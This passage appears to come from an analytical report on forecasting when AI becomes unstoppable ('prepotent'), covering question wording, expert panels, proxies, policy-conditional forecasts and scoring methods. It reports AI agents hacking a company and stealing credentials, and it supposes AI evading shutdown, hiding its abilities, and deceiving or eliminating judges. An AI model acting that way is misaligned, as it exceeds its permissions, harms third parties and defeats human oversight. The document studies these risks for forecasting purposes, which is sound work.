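Measuring the change is difficult. One of the institute's other questions asked whether, by 2070, world GDP in some year would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. But a single year of such growth would not match humanity's effect on the Earth so far. It would take about 33 such years in a row for output to grow a hundredfold:

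1.15³³ ≈ 101

The GDP question also excludes anything produced by AI that humans don't control. This makes it a poor test for prepotence, because an unstoppable AI could cover a continent with factories without adding to the total. Physical measures, such as the land an AI occupies or the energy it uses, would not have this flaw.

The indispensable economy passes the test because it is growing so fast. If AI had taken over people's jobs but kept output the same, the Earth might look much as it did before. Such a system would still be transformative under the version of Karnofsky's definition based on the jobs of 2016, but it probably would not be prepotent under Critch and Krueger's definition, however much people depended on it.

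### How the version changes a forecast date

Suppose AI capability is at level 4 in 2026, on the invented scale used earlier, and that AI becomes unstoppable at level 6 under the loose version, level 8 under the middle version and level 12 under the strict one. The date is:

2026 + (threshold − 4) ÷ levels gained per year

A forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of slow progress (half a level a year), a 50% chance of medium progress (one level) and a 25% chance of fast progress (two levels).

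| Version | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 | 100% |
| Middle | 2034 | 2030 | 2028 | 75% |
| Strict | 2042 | 2034 | 2030 | 25% |

The same person, with the same beliefs about AI, could honestly answer 25%, 75% or 100%. Agreement can also be misleading. Someone who expects slow progress and uses the loose version would say 2030, and so would someone who expects progress four times as fast but uses the strict version. Averaging their answers would hide that they disagree about both how fast AI will progress and what the question means.

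These dates are for the unstoppability clause alone. If AI also has to reach level 9 before it could transform the Earth, then with medium progress it becomes prepotent in 2031 under both the loose and middle versions, and in 2034 under the strict one. The loose and middle versions give the same date because AI is already unstoppable under both by the time it can transform the Earth.

Better wording would still leave large disagreements. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force deciding the future and hold at least as much power over humans as humans held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Different readings of the same question seem unlikely to account for most of that 405-year gap.

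### Asking a panel

Nobody can safely run the test, so one substitute is to ask experts what would happen. The institute planned to use a panel for its main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of the panel believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel would be researchers working on global health and wellbeing, and the other half on long-term risks.

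The voting rule can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose each of 20 panellists has a 75% chance of judging an AI unstoppable, independently of the others. A simple majority would then be about 99% likely to reach that verdict. If the rule required more than 80%, at least 17 would have to agree, and the chance would fall to about 23%. Forecasters would therefore have to predict how the panel would vote as well as what the AI could do.

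People may also distrust a panel that their opponents chose. Another question was whether experts selected by the concerned group would judge that the problem of aligning AI with human aims had been solved in theory by 2030. A "yes" would have cut the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk to 2% but left the sceptics' median unchanged. For a question about US policy, the institute instead planned a panel with equal numbers of people recommended by each side.

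A testing organisation could judge the question instead of a panel, as METR was meant to do for the question about evading shutdown. Eve, a sceptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that an AI had technically met the conditions. But there are also pressures against that conclusion. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Ume thought nobody would dare to test such abilities in a sufficiently open setting. Without a test, there might be no finding, and the question could resolve "no" by default.

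A panel would be more useful if it separately estimated each number in the template, such as how long detection would take and how many people a shutdown would kill. Readers could then see which estimate determined the verdict, and replace that estimate if new evidence appeared.

### Using observable stand-ins

A question can also resolve on something observable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that recommends that a question-writing AI look for a specific indicator that is "a good proxy for a larger thing". Good proxies are hard to find here. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

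Failed shutdown attempts are an obvious proxy for prepotence, but they would give the wrong result in two of the cases. A question could resolve "yes" if at least three governments tried for 90 days to shut down an AI and it was still active. The scattered copies would meet this condition, although they are a nuisance and not prepotent. The indispensable economy is the more serious case, but it would not meet the condition because no government would try to switch it off.

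A minimum size, such as using 1% of the world's electricity, would exclude the scattered copies. To include the economy, the question would need a second indicator, perhaps whether food distributors could operate for a month with their AI switched off. They could test this one region at a time, which would be much less dangerous than a worldwide shutdown.

Even a visible event may be hard to classify. The institute asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to "disable or destroy" one of their own costly AI systems after it showed power-seeking behaviour such as hacking. The concerned group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI cancelled the credentials they had stolen and removed their messages. A judge would have to decide whether those steps were an attempt to disable the system or only to restrict it. The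 question also counts failed attempts, so a "yes" would be weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Forecasting separately with and without a new shutdown system makes the assumed defences explicit, but the difference between the two forecasts can be a very misleading estimate of the system's effect.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate the problem. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths if a government required them, because governments were most likely to require masks when many people were dying.

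Shutdown systems could produce the same effect. In this invented example, progress in AI is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to build the system if it is fast:

| Progress | Chance that governments build the system | Chance of unstoppable AI without it | Chance of unstoppable AI with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The system lowers the risk whether progress is fast or slow. But 80% of the futures in which governments build it are ones with fast progress, so the conditional forecasts are:

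with the system: 80% × 40% + 20% × 5% = 33%

without it: 20% × 60% + 80% × 10% = 20%

A minister who saw only these two results might conclude that the system made unstoppable AI more likely. Karger and colleagues recommend asking instead what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same at first. Fast and slow progress would then be equally likely in both forecasts, and the forecasts would be 22.5% with the system and 35% without it.

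Rosenberg and colleagues found other reasons for caution about conditional forecasts. They asked participants for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI caused two large disasters of increasing severity by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% when people spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. One participant put the chance of extinction after such disasters at 90%, and another put it at 6%.

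### Paying forecasters without knowing the answer

If nobody will ever observe the answer, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting one another. Karger and colleagues divide people with good records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work carefully has a reason to do the same. In an experiment on questions with known answers, people using this method were as accurate as people scored against those answers. Karger and colleagues then used it to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

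The method can reward agreement on a bad answer. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same forecast for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could win by all doing careful research or by all writing zero. If Bob and Charlie know that one forecaster always works hard, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, they have to work hard too in order to win.

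Private information is a bigger problem for questions about AI. A forecaster has a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the fact is a confidential test result at an AI company, each person's chance may be close to zero, and adding people would hardly help.

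The choice of group also affects the answer. On the question about evading shutdown, a forecaster asked to predict the sceptics' answer should have said about 1%, and one asked to predict the concerned group's answer should have said about 25%. Choosing people with good forecasting records doesn't settle which group to trust, because those records mostly come from questions that resolve within a year or two.

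*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one after another. After each forecast the market may close at random, and nearly everyone is then paid according to how close their forecast was to the last one. With a 5% chance of closing each time, the market would last for 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast is used in place of the true outcome because the last forecaster has seen more information than the others. But if an AI has hidden its abilities from everyone, the last forecaster may be as wrong as the first.

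### When nobody is left to judge

A prepotent AI might kill the judges, or leave them alive but control what they read. Question writers sometimes deal with extinction by adding a rule. In its GDP question, for example, the institute tells forecasters to assume that if humanity goes extinct, one person of working age remains and produces one good of minimal value. The rule gives the question an answer, but no one would be there to record it or pay the winners.

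This gives forecasters a reason to understate the danger. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that AI will become unstoppable by the deadline, and that in half of those cases nobody would be able to score the forecast. Out of 100 possible futures, 15 would end with a judge recording "yes", 70 with a judge recording "no" and 15 with no judge at all. A forecaster who cared only about the score would consider the 85 futures with a judge and answer:

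15 ÷ 85 ≈ 18%

Deceived judges would make this worse. If the AI persuaded them to record "no" in the other 15 futures, the best-scoring forecast would fall to 15%, half the probability the forecaster believed.

Organisers can avoid some of this by paying forecasters before the deadline. They could score forecasts every year against the results of shutdown drills, or pay forecasters immediately for accurately predicting another group's estimates. Forecasters would then lose nothing by giving a high estimate for a disaster that might leave nobody alive to confirm it, provided they expected the other group to be equally frank.
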